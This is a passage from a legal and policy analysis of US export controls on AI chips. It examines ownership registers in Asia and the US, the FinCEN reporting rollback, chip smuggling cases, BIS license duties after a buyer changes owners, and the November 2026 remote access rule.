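| Singapore (2020, tightened 2025) | 25% | Seven days after the controller tells the company, then two business days | Nobody, apart from the company's officers and service providers | Mostly by the firms that set companies up, with few audits |
| Malaysia (2024) | 20% | 14 days | Not the general public | Mainly by the company |
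| UAE (2023) | 25% | 15 days | Not the general public | Mainly by the company |
| Hong Kong (2018) | More than 25% | No central filing, because the company keeps the register | Not the general public | By the company |
| Cayman Islands (2024) | 25% | 30 days | People who can show a legitimate interest | By corporate service providers |
| China (2024) | 25% | 30 days | Banks, for customer checks | Partly through banks' discrepancy reports |
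| United States (2026) | 25%, or substantial control | 30 days, for certain foreign-formed companies only | Banks, with the company's consent | FinCEN does not verify filings |

None of these places lets a chip seller search its beneficial ownership register freely. The Cayman Islands comes closest, because someone considering a business deal with a company can apply for access. But the applicant has to connect the request to preventing money laundering or terrorist financing, and it isn't obvious that checking for a headquarters in Shanghai would qualify.

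The UAE row leaves out the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own registrars and rules. A seller dealing with an Emirati buyer has to find out which registrar is responsible before it can judge how far to trust the buyer's papers. Malaysia's threshold is the strictest in the table, but its rules are recent. RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review* reports that FATF couldn't fully assess some of the changes because Malaysia had made them shortly before the evaluators arrived.

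Hong Kong and mainland China matter mainly when they appear higher up a buyer's ownership chain. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a seller can tell that a Hong Kong buyer needs a license for advanced chips without identifying the buyer's owners. If the buyer is in Malaysia, the seller has to find out whether its parent is a Hong Kong company, and an ordinary shareholder list is often enough to show this.

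BIS is somewhat better placed than a seller because it can ask another government for help. But FATF's system of cooperation exists mainly to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, and a breach of US export rules may not be a crime in the country that receives the request. Tracing an ownership chain through Malaysia, Singapore and the Cayman Islands could take three requests, and BIS would need the answer to each before it could make the next.

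### The United States exempted its own companies

The United States now collects less about its own companies than most of these places do about theirs. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a national ownership database, run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Supporters hoped the database would help investigators uncover abuses of shell companies (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). The reporting duty began on January 1, 2024 (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). It applied to most small companies, American or foreign, and FinCEN had expected more than 32 million to file.

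In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting all domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners. A final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) described the old requirement as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said removing it would not compromise national security. FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about anyone it reasonably believes is a US person.

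As of December 5, 2026, the duty to report owners to FinCEN covers only certain companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in a US state, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. Those companies still have to name their foreign owners. Where a company was formed therefore matters more than its owner's nationality. If Lin registers a Malaysian company in Texas, that company may have to report Lin to FinCEN, but a new company Lin forms in Delaware does not have to report anything.

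Since November 2026, a Malaysian data center has been able to avoid BIS's new license requirement by having a US parent. If that parent is a Delaware company, FinCEN keeps no current record of who owns it. BIS can still ask the exporter or the company, but it can't check the answer against a federal register.

Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) suggests this may not be the end of the act for domestic companies. Congress hasn't repealed the law, so a later administration could try to restore the requirement. It would have to rebuild much of the database, because a new rule wouldn't recover the deleted records.

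### Would ownership reports have exposed the fronts?

In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people with using Janford Realtor, LLC, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips in the United States and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in any real estate transactions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, that investigators stopped two further shipments, and that the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. According to the indictment, none of the four had applied for a license.

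The defendants are presumed innocent, and Gerut was still describing the case as a set of allegations in May 2026.

Janford is a weaker argument for the ownership database that FinCEN abandoned than it seems. According to prosecutors, Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen in Tampa, and Cham Li, a Chinese national in California, owned and controlled the company themselves, without a nominee, so an accurate report would have named them. Li's nationality might have led someone to look more closely, but plenty of Chinese nationals own American businesses, and neither test in US chip law depends on an owner's nationality.

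The database might still have come too late, because the alleged exports began in October 2024 and the original timetable gave companies that existed before 2024 until January 2025 to file. The supplier also sold to Janford within the United States, so it did not need an export license and had less reason to apply the headquarters test. The duty to apply for a license fell on Janford as the exporter, and therefore on the people who allegedly meant to break the law.

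A realty company gave itself away by shipping AI chips to Southeast Asia. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney, as saying, "It was a round peg in a square hole." An ownership report doesn't include a company's line of work or its customers. It would have been more useful later, once agents suspected Ho and Li and wanted to know what other companies they owned.

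Alan Hao Hsu, who has pleaded guilty in a similar case in Texas, ran a company near Houston called Hao Global LLC. It bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them under false descriptions such as "adapter modules". KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney in Houston, who called it a shell company with virtually no assets. Companies and people with ties to China paid for the scheme through more than $50 million in wire transfers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in the wider investigation.

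Hsu's company had his middle name in its name, so the hidden party was whoever sent the money, not Hsu as beneficial owner. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner includes the person on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction, but company registers record only owners and controllers, and it is left to banks to identify the parties to individual deals. For fronts like these, a supplier could learn more by asking how a company with no assets can afford tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

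Ownership reports are more useful when the buyer is a real business with a hidden parent. If DataCo runs a real data center, its business and customers may look normal, and the Fund's place in the ownership chain may be the only problem.

### How accurate are the registers?

Singapore's register is a useful test because the country has money, capable officials and a strong interest in its reputation as a financial center. FATF found that about 91% of companies and limited liability partnerships had filed their ownership information. The other 9% probably amounts to tens of thousands of entities. ACRA had audited the ownership information of less than 1% of those that filed, and it didn't focus those audits on riskier kinds of business.

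Singapore relies instead on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients and file their papers. These firms must identify the owners themselves. ACRA supervises them, but it did not inspect 45% of them, all of which it considered lower risk, during the period FATF reviewed. Kyckr says ACRA proactively verifies what companies submit and has had a specialized unit since 2023. Both accounts can be true, since an active unit can still reach very few companies, but a seller should give more weight to FATF's figures.

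Even the 91% is weak evidence about the companies that matter here, because Lin has a strong reason to file falsely and owners with nothing to hide do not. A register could be wrong about most of the companies that hold chips for someone in China even if it is right about nearly every ordinary business in Singapore.

FATF nonetheless rated Singapore highly overall. According to Comsure's *FATF Praises Singapore AML* (2026), its effectiveness was "substantial" in eight of eleven areas and "moderate" in the other three, including ownership transparency. In a question published by Singapore's Ministry of Law, a member of parliament cited FATF's finding that the country was only partially compliant with the technical requirements for ownership transparency, and asked how the government would improve verification. The record elsewhere is generally worse. In 2023, FATF found that only 9% of the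 countries it had evaluated were effective at preventing the misuse of companies, the lowest share for any of its goals.

In the best-known experiment on this subject, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their ownership confidential. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 service providers in 182 countries. They randomly varied what the supposed customer said, such as mentioning the international identification rules or offering to pay extra for confidentiality.

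Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules made no clear difference, but offering them more money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

The random design makes those comparisons credible, but the researchers stopped before forming any companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. They also sent the emails about a decade before FATF revised Recommendation 24, and many places have tightened their laws since. The finding about tax havens still matters for a seller who worries about a company registered in the Cayman Islands but not about one registered in Delaware. Countries such as Singapore still depend on service providers to identify owners,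 the step that often failed in the experiment.

In 2016 the UK opened a free public register of "people with significant control" of companies, but for years it accepted entries without checking them. The campaign group Global Witness analysed the data for *The Companies We Keep* (2018) and found more than 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, including one not yet born. Most of these were presumably typing errors, since someone hiding the real owner would name a plausible adult, but they showed that nobody was checking even the dates of birth.

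In 2023 Parliament gave the UK registrar power to question and reject filings, and in November 2025 the registrar began to phase in compulsory identity checks for directors and owners. These changes should remove the unborn shareholders from the register. They will do less about people like Tan, who has real identity papers but falsely claims to own the company.

### Privacy and openness

Outsiders could find the errors in the British register because it was public. Singapore's register isn't public, and even FATF's evaluators didn't receive a count of the companies that had listed another corporation as their beneficial owner. Public registers also help people who have no access to closed ones, such as journalists and sellers in other countries. For chip controls, this is a strong argument for public registers, because the seller who has to apply the headquarters test and the officials who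 enforce it are nearly always outside the buyer's country.

The argument against making these registers public is that most people in them have done nothing wrong. Kidnappers and blackmailers can use a public entry to learn who is rich, and stalkers can use it to start looking for someone. Once others have copied the data, the owner can't make it private again. Such fears prompted the challenge to Luxembourg's register that reached the EU Court of Justice. In November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the court struck down the EU rule that gave the general public access to ownership data. It held that the rule interfered with the rights to private life and data protection more than the fight against money laundering required.

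Several EU countries closed their registers to the public within days. But the court accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information, and a 2024 EU directive made legitimate interest the basis for access. The directive also gives access to people who are about to do business with a company and want to rule out a link to money laundering or related crimes. Countries had until July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

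Access of this kind would suit chip sales better than either extreme. A seller needs to see the owners only of the company that has just ordered several thousand chips, not of every company in Malaysia, and a company that places such an order has a weaker claim to secrecy than a small family business. The main obstacle is that lawmakers wrote the access rules to combat money laundering, so a registrar could reasonably refuse an applicant who only wants to know where a parent company has its headquarters.

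ACRA lets a company's officers see its entry in the central register, so a seller could also ask HoldCo's directors for a copy before agreeing to ship. The copy would be only as accurate as what HoldCo filed. But if the directors had told ACRA one thing and the seller another, they would have to alter the document or refuse to hand it over, and a refusal would give the seller a good reason to hold the shipment.

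## What does an export approval require after the buyer changes hands?

A BIS license allows an exporter to ship stated goods to stated parties for a stated use. If one of those parties gets a new owner, the exporter should generally report the change and apply for a new license before shipping more. The rules are much less clear about chips that have already arrived. As of December 5, 2026, nothing in the EAR plainly requires a data center operator to seek new permission when its shares are sold, although it may have to if it starts providing computing power to different people.

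### Whom a license binds

An application for AI chips can name several parties. The *purchaser* agrees to buy the chips, an *intermediate consignee* such as a freight forwarder handles them on the way, the *ultimate consignee* receives them, and the *end user* uses them. One company can have more than one role. DataCo, the invented Malaysian company, would probably be the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the end user.

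*Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides and issues licenses, limits a license to the items, uses and parties that the applicant described. A license also caps the number of chips and their total value, and normally lasts four years. BIS can add conditions that narrow it further.

The exporter holds the license and is responsible for using it properly. It must tell the other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them, and BIS sometimes requires it to get their written acknowledgment. BIS could use such a condition to make DataCo report any sale of its shares. Outsiders can't easily tell how often BIS does this, because it keeps information about license applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves its release.

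License conditions also lapse if the chips later become exportable without a license, so the exporter and the foreign buyer no longer have to follow them. Suppose BIS dropped its license requirement for Malaysia while the two Malaysian engineers still owned DataCo. The engineers could then apparently sell DataCo to a Chinese buyer without reporting the sale, even if a license condition had required a report.

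Part 750's procedure for transferring a license is for replacing the exporter, so DataCo's new owner couldn't use it to take over the approval. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. It can stop a shipment, and if the chips are already at sea, it can order the carrier to unload or return them. These powers are of little use once the chips are in DataCo's racks, because revoking a license doesn't recover chips that have already been delivered.

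The clearest rule about a buyer's ownership is in a paragraph about name changes. If the buyer, DataCo, renames itself, the exporter can ask BIS to approve the new name on the license, but only if DataCo has not had a change in ownership, a merger or another change in legal status since BIS issued the license. The exporter must state whether any of these has happened. If one has, the exporter "should" submit a new application.

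This shows that BIS considers a change in ownership material. But if DataCo changes hands and keeps its name, nobody has a reason to make the request, so nobody has to make the statement. BIS also doesn't say in that paragraph how much of a company has to change hands. A sale of all of DataCo's shares surely counts, but a sale of 30% might not. It is also debatable whether a sale of HoldCo, DataCo's Singapore parent, counts as a change in DataCo's ownership, because DataCo's only registered shareholder stays the same.

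### The duty to correct earlier statements

Two provisions require people to keep BIS informed after they apply. The first is *§ 748.6 General instructions for license applications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It treats the answers in an application as "continuing representations". While the license is valid, the exporter must promptly report any material change in the order or in the facts of the transaction, even if it has already shipped everything.

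The second is section 764.2(g) in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 764*, which covers violations and penalties. Anyone who has made a representation, statement or certification must tell BIS in writing when a material fact changes "from that previously represented". The duty has no end date, and it begins as soon as the person has information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that the fact has changed or may change.

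The second duty depends heavily on what the applicant told BIS. Suppose the application stated that two Malaysian engineers own DataCo through HoldCo. If they sell HoldCo, that statement becomes false and the exporter has to correct it. If the application stated only that HoldCo owns DataCo, that statement remains true after the sale. If it gave only DataCo's name, address and plans for the chips, the sale might not make any of that information false.

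The duty in section 748.6 is broader, because it covers facts relating to the transaction whether or not the application mentioned them. An exporter could hardly argue that a new Chinese parent is immaterial when BIS treats Chinese-owned buyers so differently. But this duty falls on the exporter, who may not hear that the buyer has been sold. Those buying and selling the shares certainly know, but they may never have told BIS anything.

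DataCo is in between. It probably described itself to the exporter in writing, and section 764.2(g)'s ban on false statements expressly covers those that reach BIS through another person. DataCo therefore probably has its own duty to correct what it said, though BIS may find it hard to enforce that duty against a Malaysian company that no longer buys anything American.

### One buyer, four dates

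The effect of selling the buyer depends on when the sale happens. Suppose a US seller applies in January 2027 to ship 4,000 H100s to DataCo, and truthfully reports that the two engineers own it. BIS approves the application in April, and the seller ships 2,000 chips in June and 2,000 in October. At some point the engineers sell HoldCo to a large company in Shanghai that isn't on any US list. DataCo's ultimate parent now has its headquarters in China, so it is clear how the headquarters test applies to any new shipment.

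If the buyer changes hands in February, before approval, the seller must report the change, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will probably refuse the license. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China whose parent companies are headquartered in China.

If the seller doesn't hear about the sale, BIS may approve the license in April based on an answer that is two months out of date. Part 750 makes a license void from the day it was issued if the application contained a false or misleading representation. The answer was true in January, but BIS could argue that a continuing representation has to be true on the day the license is issued. The seller could reply that failing to update a true statement is a separate violation and doesn't make the statement false. The wording supports either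 argument. If BIS is right, the June shipment had no valid license, even though the seller acted in good faith.

**If DataCo is taken over in May, after approval but before shipment,** the license still names DataCo, which still exists. A seller who learns of the takeover has to report it immediately and should submit a new application. It is uncertain whether the old license would cover the June shipment, but relying on it would be reckless, because BIS approved a sale to a Malaysian-owned company and the seller knows that DataCo no longer is one. A seller who hasn't learned of the takeover is in a better position. But under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so ignoring newspaper reports of the takeover would be a weak defense.

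If the buyer is sold in August, between the June and October shipments, the June shipment is still lawful. The October shipment is in the same position as the whole order would have been after a sale in May, so the seller should hold it and apply again.

Sellers with a standing order can easily miss or ignore a change like this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page, Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, had been supplying a Chinese company that BIS added to the Entity List in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials sent the company about $126 million of equipment through South Korea without a license. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. This customer was listed rather than sold, but in both situations a buyer that was acceptable for one delivery is not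 acceptable for the next.

A seller who discovers the problem after the October shipment has a strong reason to disclose it. Bosch, the German engineering company, disclosed its own unlicensed shipments to Huawei and agreed in June 2026 to pay BIS half the value of the goods. The two cases differ in other ways, so disclosure may not explain the whole gap, but BIS treats disclosure as a mitigating factor.

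If the buyer is sold in December, after delivery, the seller must still report the sale if it learns of it, because the license is valid until April 2031. The duty in section 748.6 ends after that date. BIS could argue that the duty in section 764.2(g) continues for as long as the chips matter. The seller could answer that section 748.6 sets the limit because it was written specifically for licenses.

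After a December sale, DataCo will have a problem only if it wants more chips. BIS would presumably refuse to approve another batch of H100s, because DataCo would then have a Chinese parent.

### Selling the chips or selling the company

DataCo's owners can pass the business to the Shanghai company in two ways. DataCo can sell its chips to the Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary, or the owners can sell HoldCo and leave the chips where they are. The commercial result could be almost identical, but export law treats the two sales differently.

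If DataCo sells the chips to the subsidiary, the subsidiary becomes their new end user. This is a *transfer (in-country)*, a change in the end use or end user of a controlled item within one foreign country. It needs a license both because the new user has a Chinese parent and because Malaysia is now one of the countries where such transfers generally need one. An exporter can rely on an existing license for transfers between users already named on it, but the subsidiary is not one of them.

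If the owners sell HoldCo, the chips stay with DataCo in the same racks. On the most natural reading, the sale isn't a transfer, because neither the end user nor the end use has changed. The headquarters test applies only to an export, reexport or transfer, so the sale would not trigger it. BIS's May 2026 assurance that data centers could keep using their chips is consistent with this reading, although BIS can withdraw the assurance. The assurance also covered storage, disposal and servicing, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

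There is also a reasonable case for the other side. BIS reads the headquarters test as covering chips supplied on behalf of a Chinese company, even if someone else receives them. If the Shanghai company decides what DataCo uses its chips for, the Shanghai company looks like the real user and DataCo looks more like its agent. BIS also treats a change in ownership as material to a license, so it would be strange if the buyer's ownership were grounds for requiring a new application in May but irrelevant in December.

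This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a fact can be relevant to whether BIS should permit a shipment without being a shipment. The argument about the real user is stronger, but it depends on what the new owner does. A Shanghai investor who collects dividends and leaves the managers alone has not obviously become the real user, but an investor who tells DataCo to drop its customers and train the parent's models probably has.

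A merger falls between these two cases. If DataCo merges into the Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary and ceases to exist, the chips belong to a different legal person even though nobody sold them separately. BIS would have a good argument that the end user had changed.

The answer also affects people who took no part in the sale. Section 764.2(e) bars anyone from using, servicing, financing or buying an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If selling HoldCo without a license were a violation, a technician who knew about it could not lawfully repair DataCo's servers, and a bank that knew could not finance them. BIS could settle the question by publishing guidance on whether the sale of a company that holds licensed chips is a transfer.

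### What the November 2026 rule added

BIS has done more to regulate who uses installed chips than who owns them. Its remote access rule (Federal Register document 2026-23529) took effect on November 19, 2026.

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, lets a data center provide at most 12 million TPP to Chinese and other restricted companies without a license. That is equivalent to 758 of Nvidia's H100s or 223 of its newer B300s, according to National Law Review. Four racks of 72 B300s each would exceed the limit.

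The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a data center can have far more in total. DataCo's 4,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 63 million. DataCo could provide 757 of them to Chinese companies, about 19% of its capacity, and stay just below the limit. Splitting the chips between buildings wouldn't let it provide more, because BIS adds together data centers that share resources and work "as a unified whole".

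A sale that stays below 12 million TPP can still require a license. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the older headquarters requirement covers chips if a restricted company buys them directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of the data center's computing power. If a data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to one Chinese company, it provides that company with only about 9.5 million TPP. But that is 60% of its capacity, so BIS would still expect the chips' supplier to have had a license. BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

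Section 744.24 also covers some indirect users. Under BIS's reading, computing power is "for" a Chinese company if a customer from another country uses it to train or supply AI models for that company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, but the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

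A data center that passes the limit after delivery needs authorization even for chips it already has. WilmerHale quotes the reasoning that a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one is "considered a 'transfer (in-country)'". The requirement applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

Suppose the Shanghai company buys HoldCo. If it wants to use DataCo's chips itself, DataCo can provide up to 757 H100s without triggering section 744.24 but needs authorization before providing the 758th. If it instead leaves all 4,000 to DataCo's Malaysian customers, the provision doesn't seem to apply.

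Arguably it does, since DataCo itself now has an ultimate parent in China and has access to all 63 million TPP. But this reading stretches the word "providing", which normally means supplying someone else. The argument is stronger if DataCo uses the chips to train its own models, because the computing power then goes to a Chinese-owned company even though no customer is involved. The wording that law firms quote doesn't settle this, so a data center operator in this position should ask BIS before going ahead.

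**Notices to recipients.** According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), section 744.24(e) requires a supplier that ships covered chips without a license to notify the recipient. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the supplier must tell the recipient that providing more than the limit to restricted companies will need a license, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must get it.

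After receiving the notice, an operator can hardly claim not to know about its customers. But the notice covers use of the chips, not a sale of the company. DataCo might not get one, because chips for Malaysia now generally need a license, and the supplier would have to rely on the license's conditions to tell DataCo what it must do later.

If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about who owns or controls its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about any restricted customers, unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping.

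The ownership question is broader than the headquarters test because it includes individuals. If Lin, the investor in Shanghai, personally owns a Singapore company that is one of DataCo's customers, a proper check should reveal her ownership. What the exporter should do next is less clear, because section 744.24 counts companies by their headquarters or ultimate parent, and Lin's company has no Chinese parent company. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day goes further and describes companies that individuals in China own or control as restricted users. The license requirement, as other firms quote it, supports a narrower reading, but an exporter that relies on that reading would be taking a risk.

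The check also covers the data center's customers but not its owners. The owners matter under the headquarters test, which the exporter must apply separately each time it ships.

**Existing services.** Data centers that were already providing restricted companies with this much computing power have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those that don't could face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

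The deadline is tight because operators must obtain the license by then, not just apply for it. BIS's ordinary timetable gives it up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and checks on the buyer abroad can take longer. An operator that applied on the first day could run out of time even if BIS met its own deadline. WilmerHale also notes that BIS applied the requirement to "significant" computing power without defining the word or identifying which prohibition these licenses would lift. BIS presumably meant the 12 million TPP limit.

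The new license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries exempts recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent only if the supplier reports its shipments to BIS every month. According to National Law Review (2026), each report is due on the first business day of the following month and must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. It must also list the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

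These reports could give BIS a better record of ownership than some license applications do, because they have to name each party's ultimate parent. But they describe the parent at the time of a transaction. Suppose a Delaware company owns a Malaysian data center, receives 2,000 chips for it in March and sells the data center to the Shanghai company in July. The supplier's April report was correct, and the supplier has no July shipment to report.

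Section 764.2(g) may still help, because the supplier told BIS in writing who the ultimate parent was and arguably has to correct that statement if it learns of the July sale. BIS would then learn of the change of owner even though it never issued a license. But once the supplier has been paid and has no more orders from the data center, it has little reason to keep asking about ownership.

### Does BIS have the authority to do this?

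The remote access rule rests on a disputed reading of the 2018 export control statute. The statute authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a company that rents out computing power does none of these in the ordinary sense. BIS once advised that such services were outside the EAR. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but that Congress hasn't passed. WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed the new power.

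BIS's best answer is that it is regulating the chips, not the service. A transfer includes a change in end use, and training a Chinese company's AI model is a different use from running a Malaysian hospital's software. A data center operator could respond that the use hasn't changed, because it bought the chips to rent them out and still does, only to a different customer.

I find the operator's reading closer to ordinary language, but BIS has discretion to define end uses, and the statute is meant to keep sensitive technology from certain users.

 

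The dispute also matters when a company is sold. If a new customer counts as a new end use, BIS could more easily argue that a new controlling owner counts as a new end user. If a court rejects the first argument, the second will be hard to make unless Congress changes the law.

A court may not rule soon, because the 2018 statute exempts BIS's rules from much of the usual judicial review. An operator might have to wait until BIS penalizes it and then raise the objection in its defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the rule.

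### Approvals with different terms

Some buyers receive chips under other arrangements, and a change of owner affects each of them differently.

| Approval | Does anyone have to report a change of owner? | Does the change end the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| H200 license for a buyer in China | The exporter, under the ordinary license rules | Not automatically, but unshipped chips should have a new license |
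| License-free status for named UAE companies | Possibly, if it makes an earlier statement to BIS untrue | Not clearly, though a Chinese parent would probably bring back the license requirement |
| Validated end-user status | Possibly, for the same reason | Not clearly, though a new parent can make the company ineligible |

In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China and Macau, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers won't face delays and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave. It must also list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered there.

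BIS already expects the buyer to be Chinese, so a new owner matters mainly if it is a military company or on a US list. The list of remote users puts information about their parent companies in writing, and the exporter has to keep it accurate. None of the conditions BIS summarizes in the rule's introduction covers a later sale of the Chinese buyer itself, so a sale would fall under the ordinary duties to report changes.

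Under the policy, BIS would consider the Shanghai company's application for H200s on its merits if the chips were for a data center in Shanghai. Oddly, BIS would presume that it should refuse the application if the same chips were for DataCo in Malaysia.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule easing controls on the UAE and approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a license. A supplement to the Export Administration Regulations, republished on the website CustomsMobile, names the approved parties. Other companies can ask to be added by requesting an advisory opinion. These include US-headquartered companies operating in the UAE, which don't get the automatic exception they would have in Malaysia.

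An approved company doesn't need a license, so there is no validity period during which an exporter must report changes. If the company asked BIS to approve it, it would probably have to correct what it told BIS about its owners when they change. BIS approved the company by name, and selling its shares doesn't change the name.

The headquarters test is a separate control, so the next shipment would probably need a license if the buyer gained a Chinese parent. But the seller has to notice the new parent, and a busy compliance officer who sees the buyer on a US government list of approved companies could easily conclude that there is nothing more to check.

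Under the **validated end user** program, BIS approves a foreign company in advance to receive certain goods without individual licenses. The November 2026 rule removed the program's data center version, but the general program remains. The data center criteria, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required the operator and all its parents and subsidiaries to have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users. A takeover by a parent with such ties would have made the operator ineligible. But the criterion didn't specify that the approval would end on the day of the takeover, so BIS might have had to learn of the takeover and act.

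BIS has withdrawn this status before, though not because of a sale. In August 2025 it ended the status for foreign-owned chip factories in China and gave them 120 days to get ordinary licenses. It said it intended to approve what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. A data center that lost its approval after a takeover might get similar treatment. Its new owner would then keep the chips already installed but have trouble getting more.

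## How can a buyer's ownership change after approval?

A data center company can get a new owner without being sold itself. It might issue new shares or default on a loan, or someone might buy a company three levels above it in the ownership chain. In some of these cases, the data center company's own register entry stays as it was when BIS approved the license. Most of these events are ordinary business, but any of them can make a seller's ownership check outdated.

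### Seven ordinary events

The examples below use DataCo at a time when the two Malaysian engineers own it through HoldCo. In the last example, Tan already holds HoldCo's shares as a nominee.

| Event | What changes | Who learns of it | Does a public filing follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers sell HoldCo | HoldCo's shareholders | Both sides, HoldCo and the Singapore registrar | Yes, in Singapore |
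| DataCo raises money by issuing new shares | Everyone's percentage, and often board seats and vetoes | DataCo, its shareholders and the investors | Usually for the shares, rarely for the vetoes |
| A lender converts its loan into shares | The lender becomes a shareholder | DataCo, the lender and usually the other shareholders | For the new shares, but often not for the loan's terms |
| A lender takes pledged shares after a default | The lender, or whoever buys from it, replaces HoldCo | HoldCo, DataCo and the lender | Yes, once the shares move |
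| Someone buys a parent several levels up | Nothing at DataCo or HoldCo | The parties to the sale and the parent's registrar or agent | Often none if the parent is private and offshore |
| A parent spins DataCo off as a separate business | The parent's stake shrinks or disappears | The parent's shareholders and DataCo | Yes, if the parent is on a stock exchange |
| Tan starts taking instructions from someone else | The person who really controls the shares | Tan and the people he acts for | None that an outsider can see |

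A loan that converts into shares can change a company's majority owner in a day. Suppose HoldCo, the engineers' company, holds all 100 shares in DataCo, and an investor has lent DataCo money under a contract that lets it take 150 new shares instead of repayment. Until the investor converts the loan, the shareholder list shows only HoldCo. Afterwards the investor holds 150 of 250 shares, or 60%, without anyone having paid anything that day.

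If a buyer's owners pledge their shares as security for a loan, control of the buyer can change before ownership does. Loan contracts commonly let the lender vote the shares as soon as the borrower defaults, and the lender may take months to sell them. Banks seldom want to run data centers, so the eventual owner is likely to be the highest bidder, whom BIS did not consider when it approved the license. Some lenders take the chips as security instead. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. A lender that seizes chips abroad and passes them to a new user has more clearly made a transfer than a lender that takes over the company that owns them.

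When someone buys a distant parent company, the shareholder lists of all the companies below it stay accurate. This makes the purchase harder to notice than any of the other events here except a change behind a nominee.

A register can also change when ultimate ownership or control has not. In May 2024 one company in the group of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, agreed to transfer its stake in the Chinese data center operator GDS to another company in the same group. GDS's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to US regulators for 2024, describes the transfer as an internal reorganization. The shareholder's ultimate parent stayed the same. GDS also controls some of its Chinese businesses through contracts with a company that five managers own in equal parts. When one of them left his post, GDS arranged for his 20% to pass to another manager. The register would show a new owner for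 a fifth of that company, even though GDS's control had not changed.

Voting power can also change when ownership doesn't. GDS has a class of shares that carry 20 votes each when shareholders elect six of its directors. At the end of 2024, these made up 2.8% of all its shares but carried about 37% of the votes in those elections. They convert into ordinary shares under certain circumstances, and most of that voting power would then disappear without anyone buying or selling a share.

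### Why data centers have so many of them

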